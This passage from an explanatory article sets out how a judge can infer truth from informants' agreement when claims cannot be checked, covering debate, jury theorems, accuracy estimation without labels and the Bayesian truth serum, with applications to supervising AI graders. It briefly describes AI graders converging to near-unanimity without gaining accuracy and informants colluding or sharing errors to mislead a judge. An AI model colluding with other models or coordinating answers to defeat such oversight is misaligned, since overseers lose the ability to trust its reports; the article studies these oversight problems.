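# Inferring truth from agreement among informed parties when the evidence cannot be checked

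## Judging without access to the evidence

People often have to rely on others who know more than they do to decide whether a claim is true. A police officer who arrives after a crime reconstructs it from what eyewitnesses remember. A journal editor relies on referees, and a company that trains an AI system may have to grade answers that nobody on its staff can check. An officer or editor with only one source must decide whether to trust it, but one with several can also compare the accounts and draw conclusions from where they agree and disagree.

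Economists call one version of this problem "information elicitation without verification". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for paying people to report truthfully when nobody can check their reports. Philosophers ask when matching testimony justifies belief, and *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a layperson should choose between specialists who contradict each other. AI safety researchers have also studied the problem since 2018, because they worry that people will soon supervise systems whose work they cannot evaluate.

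Here, the *judge* is whoever must decide the question, and the *informants* are the people or machines that have evidence on it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a simple example. Someone picks a photograph of either a cat or a dog. Alice and Bob see it, but the judge does not. The judge must decide whether it shows a cat.

### What the judge can check

Much depends on whether the judge can do any *verification*, which means checking a claim against the evidence rather than against another informant's words.

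In the first case, the photograph stays hidden for good, and the judge has only the two reports and whatever follows from comparing them. Lehmann gives the everyday examples of drug trial participants reporting whether they drank alcohol and forecasters predicting events that the person asking may not live to see. Irving and colleagues are pessimistic about argument in this situation. They point out that two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it.

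Suppose each informant can now reveal one pixel of the photograph and cannot fake it. This helps the judge far more than a single pixel would seem to. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it is brown, he can reveal that pixel and expose her. If he doesn't, he effectively concedes that the spot is green. The possibility of one check therefore discourages lying about many claims that are never checked. Irving and colleagues tried the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, though they left a formal experiment for later.

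In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. The informants could show them passages that the software marked as verbatim, up to 250 characters a turn, or at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

The fragment can also be one step of an argument. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob has to pick one he says is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge could never have done the whole count, but only needs to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count it was split from, and test whether the last number is prime.

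Finally, the judge may be able to pay to see all the evidence. An employer can hire an expert to redo a worker's task, and a funder can pay to repeat a study. It then makes sense to check a random sample of reports and reward informants based on the results. Lehmann advises comparing reports with the truth, not with each other, wherever the truth is available. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that, under conditions it describes as very natural, a judge who combines spot checks with payments for agreement between informants must make at least as many checks as one who uses spot checks alone. Comparing informants' reports with each other is useful mainly where checking is impossible or very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures a comparison scheme by the share of tasks a judge would have to check to do equally well.

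### What a second report is worth

Alice has seen something that the judge has not, which we call her *private signal*. A signal can be a glimpse of a photograph, but it can also be an answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) treats the answer that a language model privately arrives at as its signal, even if it then gives a different one. Signals are noisy, so we assume that Alice's matches the truth 80% of the time, whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. We also assume for now that she reports it honestly.

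She reports "cat". The probability of that report is 0.8 if the photograph shows a cat and 0.2 if it shows a dog, so the *likelihood ratio* is 0.8/0.2, or 4. By Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the odds before the report by this ratio to get the odds after it. If the odds were even, 1 to 1, they become 4 to 1, an 80% probability that the photograph shows a cat.

Bob, who is also right 80% of the time, reports "cat" too. How much his report adds depends on how his errors relate to Alice's. The convenient assumption is *conditional independence*. As *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, an essay on witnesses and coherence, states it, one witness's assertion does not change the probability of the other's once the truth of the matter is fixed. That qualification is essential because two competent witnesses are looking at the same thing and so will agree more often than chance. In this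 example, hearing "cat" from Alice raises the chance of hearing it from Bob from 50% to 68%. The assumption rules out any further connection, such as a shadow that fools them both.

Given conditional independence, the judge multiplies the odds by four again, which makes them 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 photographs, Alice and Bob are both right on 64, both wrong on 4 and split on 32, so they are right on 64 of the 68 where they agree.

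If Bob never looked at the picture and merely repeats whatever Alice says, he was certain to say "cat" once she had, whichever animal is in the picture. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the judge stays at 80%. Barnett, a philosopher who writes on how to pool expert opinion, states the general rule that when a judge could have predicted with certainty that two or more thinkers would agree, their shared belief provides only as much evidence as one thinker's belief would alone.

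Real cases tend to fall between full independence and pure copying. Suppose Bob tosses a coin, copying Alice on heads and judging for himself on tails. The two are now both right 72% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 72 cases out of 84, or 86%, compared with 80% for Alice alone. Agreement without full independence can still add something. *When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that he was wrong to rely on a general principle that it cannot, and this example supports that argument, at least for partial dependence.

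Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. Write p₁ and p₂ for the rates at which two readers wrongly accept false claims, and ρ for the correlation between those errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess. With both error rates at 20% and the correlation of 0.5 that Bob's coin produces, the chance overlap is 4% and the excess is 8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation in pairs drawn from 15 open-weight language models. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, it was about 0.25, and both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims put to them.

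The starting probability and the credibility of each informant matter as much as independence. If only one photograph in twenty shows a cat, the same two agreeing reports give the judge odds of 16 to 19 that it is a cat, or 46%, so "dog" is still the better bet. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, reports a result from formal epistemology that agreement does not raise the probability of truth unless the witnesses have some individual credibility. An informant who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a judge who starts at 50% stays there even if a hundred such informants agree.

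### Disagreement bounds error, and agreement does not

When Alice says "cat" and Bob says "dog", the two likelihood ratios cancel. The judge is back at even odds about this photograph, but now knows for certain that either Alice or Bob is wrong.

Over many photographs this becomes a usable bound. Suppose the two disagree on 30% of them. On a yes/no question exactly one of two disagreeing informants is mistaken, so every disagreement adds one error to somebody's total. When they agree, they add either no errors or two. Write *d* for the rate of disagreement, *b* for the rate at which both are wrong, and *e* for each informant's error rate. Then

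e(Alice) + e(Bob) = d + 2b.

This rearranges an equation from Platanios, Blum and Mitchell's *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Since *b* cannot be negative, the two error rates must sum to at least *d*, here 30%, so the worse informant must be wrong at least 15% of the time. The proof does not assume independence, so the bound holds even if Bob sometimes copies Alice or deliberately contradicts her. It also holds with more than two possible answers, because at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong.

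The bound can be very loose. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, each marked as a win for one side or a tie by two graders, GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators. Their grades differ on 9 of the 25, so between them they made at least 9 errors. Measured against the majority view of human experts, they made 21. The judge also can't tell from the bound who is at fault, because error rates of 0% for Alice and 30% for Bob fit the data as well as 15% each. The bound also assumes that every question has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel says that when this isn't true, the problem may be the test.

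The judge could infer a little more if the informants were independent. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake consider two classifiers trained by the same method on separately drawn data. If the two disagree on 30% of cases, their average error must be at least 18%, compared with 15% without independence. The next section examines how far this reasoning extends to three or more informants.

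If Alice and Bob agree on everything, the equation reduces to e(Alice) = e(Bob) = *b*, and *b* can be anything from 0 to 100%. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) centres his approach on the fact that disagreement rules out some assessments of the experts, while complete agreement rules out none. Madani and colleagues give the extreme example of a learning method that produces a model which always returns the same answer. Two copies of that model never disagree, however inaccurate they are.

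*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven AI models separately judged whether pieces of code were correct, saw one another's verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning, and then judged again. On the 291 pieces that Shu could follow through every round, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after a single exchange, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Someone who saw only the verdicts given after the exchange would have found the panel nearly unanimous, with no way of knowing that the added agreement had come with almost no change in accuracy.

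The 94% in the earlier example still holds because the judge knew in advance that both informants were right 80% of the time and that their errors were independent. Agreement is strong evidence when the judge has such knowledge from another source, but the judge cannot get it from the reports alone.

### Honest mistakes and interested reports

So far Alice has told the judge what she saw, and the judge has only had to *aggregate*, which means combining honest but noisy reports into the best possible estimate. Now suppose that she earns a commission whenever the judge decides "cat", so she says "cat" whatever she sees. Her eyesight is as good as before, but the likelihood ratio of her report is now 1 instead of 4, and a judge who still multiplies by 4 will consistently overestimate the odds of "cat". The judge can't recover the information she withheld by combining the reports differently.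 The judge also has to give her a reason to be honest, which is a problem of *incentives*.

The problem can arise without bribery. Lehmann adds that a rational informant will not look carefully if doing so takes effort and the fee is the same either way.

Even rare checks can help a good deal. Suppose the judge opens the photograph with probability *q* and pays Alice $10 if it shows that her report is correct. She has seen a dog and is 80% sure of it. Reporting "dog" earns her 8*q* dollars on average and reporting "cat" earns her 2*q*, so she does better by reporting honestly for any *q* above zero. Lehmann makes the same point about asking people whether ten studies would replicate, where the prospect that somebody will repeat at least one of them is enough. But this assumes that Alice cares only about the payment. If someone offers her a dollar to say "cat", she does better by reporting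 honestly only when 6*q* exceeds 1, so the judge must open more than one photograph in six.

When *q* is zero, the judge can score Alice only against other informants' reports. Alice and Bob are then playing a game with each other, and they may do better by coordinating on something other than the truth. Lehmann also distinguishes informants who want only their reward from those who care what the judge decides, such as a political adviser with views of her own. Informants who care about the decision require different mechanisms.

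### The question about debate

Debate is a procedure for informants who care very much what the judge decides. Two of them argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers, and each tries to win. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single informant argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In the standard design, that answer is wrong half the time. In the experiment with unread stories, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the wider record as mixed.

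The source of those ten points is not obvious. When the organisers assign the debaters opposite sides, the judge knows in advance that they will disagree, so their disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, for the same reason that a copied report does. The gain must come from something else. It could come from a finer pattern, namely which statements an opponent attacks and which she lets stand. Or it could come from the fragments of evidence that debaters put in front of the judge, with the pattern of dispute at most showing where to look. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because in its tests with AI judges, debate helped only where the judge treated a critic's objection as a claim to check and not as testimony. Can patterns of agreement and disagreement explain why debate helps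 a judge who cannot verify the claims, and would that explanation still hold if the debaters colluded or had both learned the same mistake?

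## Counting votes and estimating accuracy from agreement

A judge with more than two informants can simply count votes. The classic argument for doing so is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member independently has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. Then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority than a smaller one (among groups of odd size, which cannot tie), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

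If three informants answer independently and each is right 80% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and exactly two on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such informants, the figure is 94.2%. More voters can make up for weak judgement. When each voter is right only 60% of the time, the majority among three voters is right 65% of the time, and the majority among 101 voters about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority among 101 is right only about 2% of the time. The judge therefore needs some reason to think that the voters do better than chance before counting their votes.

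A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because they still have causes in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the examples of witness reports heard by all the jurors, shared concepts and methods, and the heat of the room. If a convincing witness is lying, most of the jurors will probably go wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann have a version of the theorem that allows for this. Suppose that the evidence is sound in 90% of trials, where each juror is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 10%, where each is right only 30% of the time. A single juror is then right in 66% of trials and a majority of three in 73%. Adding more jurors never raises accuracy above 90%, because a very large jury is almost always wrong when the evidence misleads. To do better, the judge has to ask the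 jurors for something other than their votes, such as predictions of how the others will vote.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A simple majority also gives everyone the same weight. If Alice is right 90% of the time and Bob and Carol are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time, so the judge would do better to listen to Alice alone. When errors are independent, the best rule is to multiply likelihood ratios. Alice's is 9, and Bob's and Carol's multiply to about 5.4, so the judge should side with Alice even when both of them contradict her. But to use this rule, the judge must know how accurate each informant is, and he has no answer key to measure that with.

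Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their method is iterative, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) describe in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. The judge starts with a guess at the right answers, usually the majority's, and estimates each informant's error rates as if that guess were correct. He then uses those error rates to weight the votes, which gives him a better guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

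Suppose the true accuracies are 90% for Alice, 80% for Bob and 70% for Carol. Scoring them against the majority's answers gives estimates of 89%, 85% and 77%. Bob and Carol look better than they are because their own answers help determine the majority. The next pass, which treats each answer as probable rather than certain, lowers Bob's and Carol's estimates to 82% and 72%, and later passes move all three slowly towards the true figures. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though Parisi and colleagues warn that it often settles on a solution that is only locally optimal.

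With three informants, some algebra shows why agreement contains this information at all. Assume that half the questions have the answer "yes", that each informant is as accurate on these as on the others, and that their errors are independent. Write *p* for an informant's accuracy and let *a* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Rescale agreement in the same way, so that *c* is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Alice and Bob agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

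p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + a₁a₂)/2.

It follows that c₁₂ = a₁a₂. Likewise c₁₃ = a₁a₃ for Alice and Carol, and c₂₃ = a₂a₃ for Bob and Carol. The judge can observe all three of these *c* values. Multiplying the two that involve Alice and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves a₁², so

a₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃).

If Alice, Bob and Carol have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, Alice and Bob agree on 74% of questions, Alice and Carol on 66%, and Bob and Carol on 62%. The *c* values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90% for Alice, and the corresponding formulas give 80% for Bob and 70% for Carol. Under these assumptions, two informants can agree more often than chance only because both their answers are related to the truth. Alice agrees with each of the others more than they agree with each other, so she must be the most accurate.

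The judge needs many questions for this. With only 100, the agreement rate between Bob and Carol could easily come out at 57% instead of 62%, and the formula would then put Alice's accuracy at 102%. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which applies the formula to noisy sources of labels in machine learning, gives a bound on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of questions and grows with the inverse fifth power of the smallest *a*. Halving that *a* makes the bound 32 times as large, so informants who are close to guessing are a serious problem.

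More data cannot determine the sign of the square root. Informants with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would also agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions. A group in which everyone is mostly right can have the same agreement rates as one in which everyone is mostly wrong. The judge needs a little outside knowledge to tell them apart. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most informants are better than random. Knowing that Alice is better than random would also be enough.

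Parisi and colleagues extend the method to many informants by putting the covariance of each pair's answers into a matrix. If errors are independent, each off-diagonal entry is the product of three numbers, one for each informant in the pair and a third common to all pairs, which depends on how unevenly the true answers split between "yes" and "no". Once they correct the diagonal, the entries of the matrix's leading eigenvector rank the informants by accuracy and can serve as weights for their votes. On simulated and real data, this weighted vote was typically more accurate than most individual informants. It was also a better starting point than the majority vote for Dawid and Skene's loop.

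### When one informant copies another

Suppose that Alice is still right 90% of the time and Bob 80%, but Carol copies every answer from Bob, so she is also right 80% of the time. Alice agrees with each of them on 74% of questions, and they agree with each other on all of them, so the *c* values are 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The formula gives Alice √(0.48 × 0.48/1) = 0.48, an accuracy of 74%. It gives Bob and Carol each √(0.48 × 1/0.48) = 1, an accuracy of 100%. A judge who believed these estimates would always side with Bob and Carol and be right on 80% of questions, whereas he would be right on 90% if he followed Alice.

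He couldn't discover the mistake with better statistics. If Bob and Carol really were infallible and worked separately, and Alice really were right 74% of the time, the three would give the same patterns of answers in the same proportions. Dependence milder than outright copying, such as the correlated errors of language models, distorts the estimates in the same direction.

With a fourth informant, the judge can tell that some informants' errors are connected, but not whose. Suppose Dan is independent of the others and right 70% of the time. If all four were independent, the products c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ would be equal, since each would be a₁a₂a₃a₄. But the first two are about 0.12 and the third is 0.32, so some errors must be connected. Carol may be copying Bob, or Bob and Carol may be infallible while Alice and Dan tend to make the same mistakes. Both explanations fit the answers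 perfectly.

Parisi and colleagues analyse a larger version of this problem, in which a "cartel" of informants aims at some target other than the truth. The cartel shows up in the matrix, which no longer reduces to one number per informant. Parisi and colleagues' weighted vote also withstands a cartel better than a majority vote does, if the cartel is small enough. The judge must again learn from elsewhere whether this condition holds, because the answers don't show which of the two targets is the truth.

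### Choosing between experts

These methods need many questions, but a layperson choosing between two doctors may have only one. Goldman calls this the "novice/2-expert" problem. The novice can't use her own opinion of the subject, so she must look for evidence about the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes trying to settle the issue oneself as extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage.

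One thing the novice might do is ask how many other experts are on each side. Goldman objects that they may be like a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing because they copy him. He then extends this to followers who are not completely slavish. Suppose that Bob repeats only 40% of Alice's claims, but is just as likely to repeat a false one as a true one. He is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", and his agreement is worthless to someone who has already heard Alice. It adds weight only if

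P(Bob agrees | Alice asserts it, and it is true) > P(Bob agrees | Alice asserts it, and it is false).

Bob might satisfy this condition by running his own experiment, or by hearing Alice's reasons and looking for objections that would have changed his mind had they succeeded. So Goldman accepts partial independence, but he doesn't think the novice can assume even that. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people should presume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman replied that experts in one field very commonly take their views from the same third person. He also thinks a small group can outweigh a large one, and says he would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

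David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that a follower's choice of whom to follow can be evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, retell his example of people who rely on a weather forecaster because they know her record. These people may be good judges of forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, their choice of that view over its rivals would still matter, because they know the field well enough to recognise who is competent in it.

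An example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose the novice thinks Alice is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right 50% of the time. Alice predicts rain, which the novice had thought 50% likely, and the novice raises the chance to 70%. Bob knows nothing about weather, but he relies on 80% of good forecasters and only 20% of useless ones. When he repeats Alice's forecast, the chance that she is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of rain rises to 82%. More followers like Bob, each choosing separately, would push the chance of rain towards 90% but never beyond, because Alice can't be more accurate than that. If the later followers chose her only because the earlier ones had, they would add much less. Coady himself uses economists' work on such "information cascades" to show what is right in Goldman's principle.

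Goldman's inequality holds in this example. A correct forecast is more likely to have come from a good forecaster, so from the novice's point of view Bob is more likely to repeat Alice when she is right (59%) than when she is wrong (30%). Bob's agreement can therefore be informative even though he never looked at the evidence. Coady's point matters most when the novice knows little about Alice, and it does not apply when her accuracy is already known.

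Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best way of learning how accurate an expert is. He notes that anyone may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Checking predictions this way is a form of verification, and it isn't possible for questions whose answers never become known.

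### Unanimity that is too good to be true

In the cases so far, another agreeing informant has helped or, at worst, made no difference, but further agreement can also make a claim less likely. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues show this with police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They add a small chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. They start from a 50% probability of guilt.

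If one line-up in a hundred is biased, a single identification raises the probability of guilt to 79%. The probability peaks at 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 59% with ten. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all identify a guilty man only about once in 700 times, but at a biased one they would all pick the suspect about a third of the time, so their unanimity mostly indicates bias. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and Gunn and colleagues find that ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

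Some dissent can therefore strengthen the case. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, the probability of guilt is 82% when nine of the ten witnesses pick the suspect and over 99% when only six do, because a fair line-up with a guilty suspect would produce about six identifications. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that required the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 members for ordinary capital cases, to acquit a defendant whom its judges unanimously found guilty.

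The result depends on two assumptions. One is that bias affects every witness and makes their choices completely uninformative. If witnesses at a biased line-up were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, a long enough run of identifications would become convincing again. The other is that honest witnesses often fail to recognise the culprit. Nobody should be suspicious when ten people at a window all say that it is raining, because honest people rarely get that wrong. The judge needs to know how often honest informants would disagree in order to decide whether unanimity is suspicious.

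### What disagreement can prove without labels

The judge needs less outside knowledge if he asks only whether the informants could all meet some minimum standard, instead of estimating how accurate they are. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel takes this approach with language models that grade the work of other models. The previous section gave the simplest case, in which the rate of disagreement sets a minimum for the graders' combined errors. His method extends this to separate standards for each kind of answer.

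Suppose two models each grade the same 100 pieces of work as pass or fail, and the user requires each grader to be right on at least 80% of the good work and at least 80% of the bad. One grader passes 90 pieces and the other passes 10. The user doesn't know how many pieces are good but can consider every possibility from 0 to 100. If fewer than 88 are good, the grader that passed 90 must have passed too much bad work. If more than 12 are good, the grader that passed 10 must have failed too much good work. Every possible number falls into at least one of these ranges, so at least one grader doesn't meet the requirement.

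The user didn't have to compare the two sets of marks piece by piece, but would have to if the totals matched. If each grader passes 50 pieces, they may have passed opposite halves, which the totals wouldn't show. Corrada-Emmanuel sets up the general search as a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve for more graders and more possible grades.

Like the disagreement bound, the alarm doesn't assume the graders are independent and doesn't identify the bad grader. In the example, the lenient grader is at fault if 5 pieces are good, and the strict grader is at fault if 95 are. The user can add a proposed answer key, but Corrada-Emmanuel treats it as one more grader. If the alarm sounds only after the key is included, the key itself may be wrong.

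Complete agreement rules nothing out, so a user who compared only Bob's and Carol's answers in the copying example would never get an alarm, whatever standard he set. But he would not wrongly conclude that they are infallible, as he would from the three-informant formula.

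## The Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

When researchers ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. A majority vote gets this question wrong, and polling more people only makes the judge more confident in the wrong answer. He could try to estimate each person's accuracy from patterns of agreement, but that takes many questions, and he may have only this one.

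In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor of management science and economics at MIT, proposed asking respondents to answer a question and to predict how many people will give each answer. He combined the two into a score called the Bayesian truth serum. Under certain assumptions, people who want a high score should answer honestly, even when nobody can check their answers. Prelec designed it for questions about subjective matters, such as opinions, but in 2017 he and two colleagues showed that the answers and predictions can also be used to identify the correct answer to a question of fact.

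### Scoring answers against predictions

As Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, sets it out, the score has two parts. The *information score* depends on the respondent's answer. Anyone who gives answer *k* receives

log(xₖ / ȳₖ),

where xₖ is the fraction of respondents who gave that answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the fractions they predicted for it. The score is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common. The *prediction score* depends on how well the respondent predicted the others. If she predicted a fraction yₖ for each answer, she receives

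Σ xₖ log(yₖ / xₖ),

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose that 65% of respondents say Philadelphia is the capital, and each of them predicts that 90% will say so. The other 35% say it isn't, but they expect to be outnumbered and predict 70% for yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 0.9^0.65 × 0.7^0.35 = 0.824 for yes and 0.1^0.65 × 0.3^0.35 = 0.147 for no. With natural logarithms, the information scores are

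yes: log(0.65/0.824) = −0.24
no: log(0.35/0.147) = +0.87.

"No" wins although nearly twice as many people said yes. The people who said no also predicted better, with a prediction score of −0.01 against −0.23. Their total score is +0.86, compared with −0.46 for those who said yes. The scores sum to zero over all respondents, so the better-informed group gains what the other group loses.

### Why an honest answer should score best

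In this example the judge could look up the capital, but the truth serum was meant for questions whose truthful answer differs from person to person and is known only to the respondent. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives the example of asking respondents whether they have ever exaggerated the deductions on a tax return.

The method relies on people treating their own behaviour as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose that people who have exaggerated predict that 30% of respondents will say yes, and people who haven't predict 10%. Alice has exaggerated. She thinks 30% is the right figure but knows that most people will guess 10%, so she expects an average prediction of about 16%. If the survey turns out as she expects, her information score will be +0.77 if she says yes and −0.18 if she says no. She therefore does better by saying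 yes, even though she knows she is in the minority. Bob has never exaggerated. He expects 10% to say yes and the average prediction to be 12%, so he thinks "yes" will be slightly less common than predicted, and he does better by saying no.

If the judge rewarded the most popular answer, Alice would have a reason to lie. With the truth serum, she and Bob should answer honestly as long as they think the others will. Game theorists call this a *truthful equilibrium*. Prelec proved that it is the only equilibrium in which anyone who deviates lowers their own score, apart from versions in which people swap the labels. If everyone who means yes says no and everyone who means no says yes, they all receive the same scores as if they had answered honestly. Lehmann adds that other, dishonest equilibria can give respondents scores at least as high as honesty does, which matters if they coordinate.

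Prelec's proof assumes a *common prior*, which means that before considering their own case, all respondents have the same beliefs about how common each answer is. Respondents with the same honest answer therefore make the same prediction. The proof also assumes that respondents care only about their scores and that there are infinitely many of them, so that no single reply affects the frequencies.

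These assumptions are unrealistic, as Weaver and Prelec admit. They doubt that people have any beliefs about others that their own preferences don't influence, and they note that like-minded people make quite different predictions. Lehmann cites public datasets in which people start from very different priors. But Alice's reasoning needs only the weaker assumptions that people who give an answer estimate it to be more common than others do, and that people expect this of one another. Psychologists have found the first many times. In a 1977 experiment that Weaver and Prelec describe, students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign reading "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than those who refused.

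### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turned the information score into a rule for judges. The judge should choose the *surprisingly popular answer*, the one that more people give than the respondents predicted. They use an ordinary average of the predictions. In the example above, the average prediction for yes is 83% but only 65% say yes, so the judge should choose no. In a real survey the gap was smaller: 67% said yes, and the average prediction was 77%. When the same survey asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, 64% said yes and the average prediction was 59%, so the majority answer was also the surprisingly popular one.

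It might seem simpler to ask people how sure they are and give more weight to confident answers. This didn't help with Philadelphia, because people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always work, even if every respondent reasons perfectly. They construct idealised versions of the two questions in which the votes and confidence levels are identical and the correct answers are opposite:

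| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The predictions differ because the respondents know something about each question that their votes don't show. Philadelphia is so well known that most people would call it the capital whether or not it was. In this model, 95% would say yes if it were the capital and 67% if it weren't. For Columbia the figures are 67% and 17%.

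The same idea explains why the surprisingly popular answer should be correct. In the example where 65% say yes, suppose everyone knows that 65% would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 97% would if it were. Suppose also that everyone starts out 70% sure that it is the capital. By Bayes' rule, someone whose own memory suggests yes then predicts that 90% will say yes, and someone whose memory suggests no predicts 70%. Each prediction is a weighted average of 97% and 65%, so anyone who is at all unsure predicts more than 65%. The actual vote for yes must therefore be lower than the average prediction.

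The general theorem for two answers works the same way. People who vote for an answer think it more likely than people who vote against it, so, by Bayes' rule, an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Respondents who don't know whether the answer is true predict a vote between the two, so on average they underestimate the vote for the correct answer, unless everyone votes for it.

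The total score also shows who is better informed. In this example, people who say no assign a probability of about 83% to the truth, that Philadelphia is not the capital, and people who say yes assign it 22%. The two groups' total scores differ by the logarithm of 83/22, or about 1.33. Prelec proved that this relationship holds generally in the truthful equilibrium. After only one question, a judge can therefore rank respondents by how much probability they assigned to the truth, without knowing the answer.

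With three or more possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues then multiply each answer's share of the vote by a correction,

V(k) = xₖ Σᵢ p(i|k)/p(k|i),

where p(i|k) is the share that people who chose *k* predict for answer *i*. The correct answer has the highest V, provided that the people who choose each answer give it more probability than anyone else does. For Philadelphia, V is 2.8 for no and 0.74 for yes.

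### How well the rule does with real crowds

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. They asked three groups of people from MIT and Princeton to judge 50 statements, each naming a state's largest city as its capital. They also asked online workers 80 trivia questions, had 25 dermatologists judge from photographs whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and asked art professionals and MIT students to estimate the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where they had also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

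The surprisingly popular rule made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on the state capitals but only 14% fewer on the trivia questions. Prelec and colleagues had chosen the trivia so that the majority would be wrong about half the time, so there were many errors to correct. But on 81% of these questions, the average prediction of the vote share was between 40% and 60%. If respondents don't know how others will vote and predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's answer.

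The artworks show how the rule can correct a bias that voting makes worse. Most people know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they guess low when they don't recognise a piece. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance. Each professional had already taken the rarity of expensive art into account, and the vote counted that rarity again for every person. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a work needed only about 25% of the votes to count as expensive.

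### When nobody knows better

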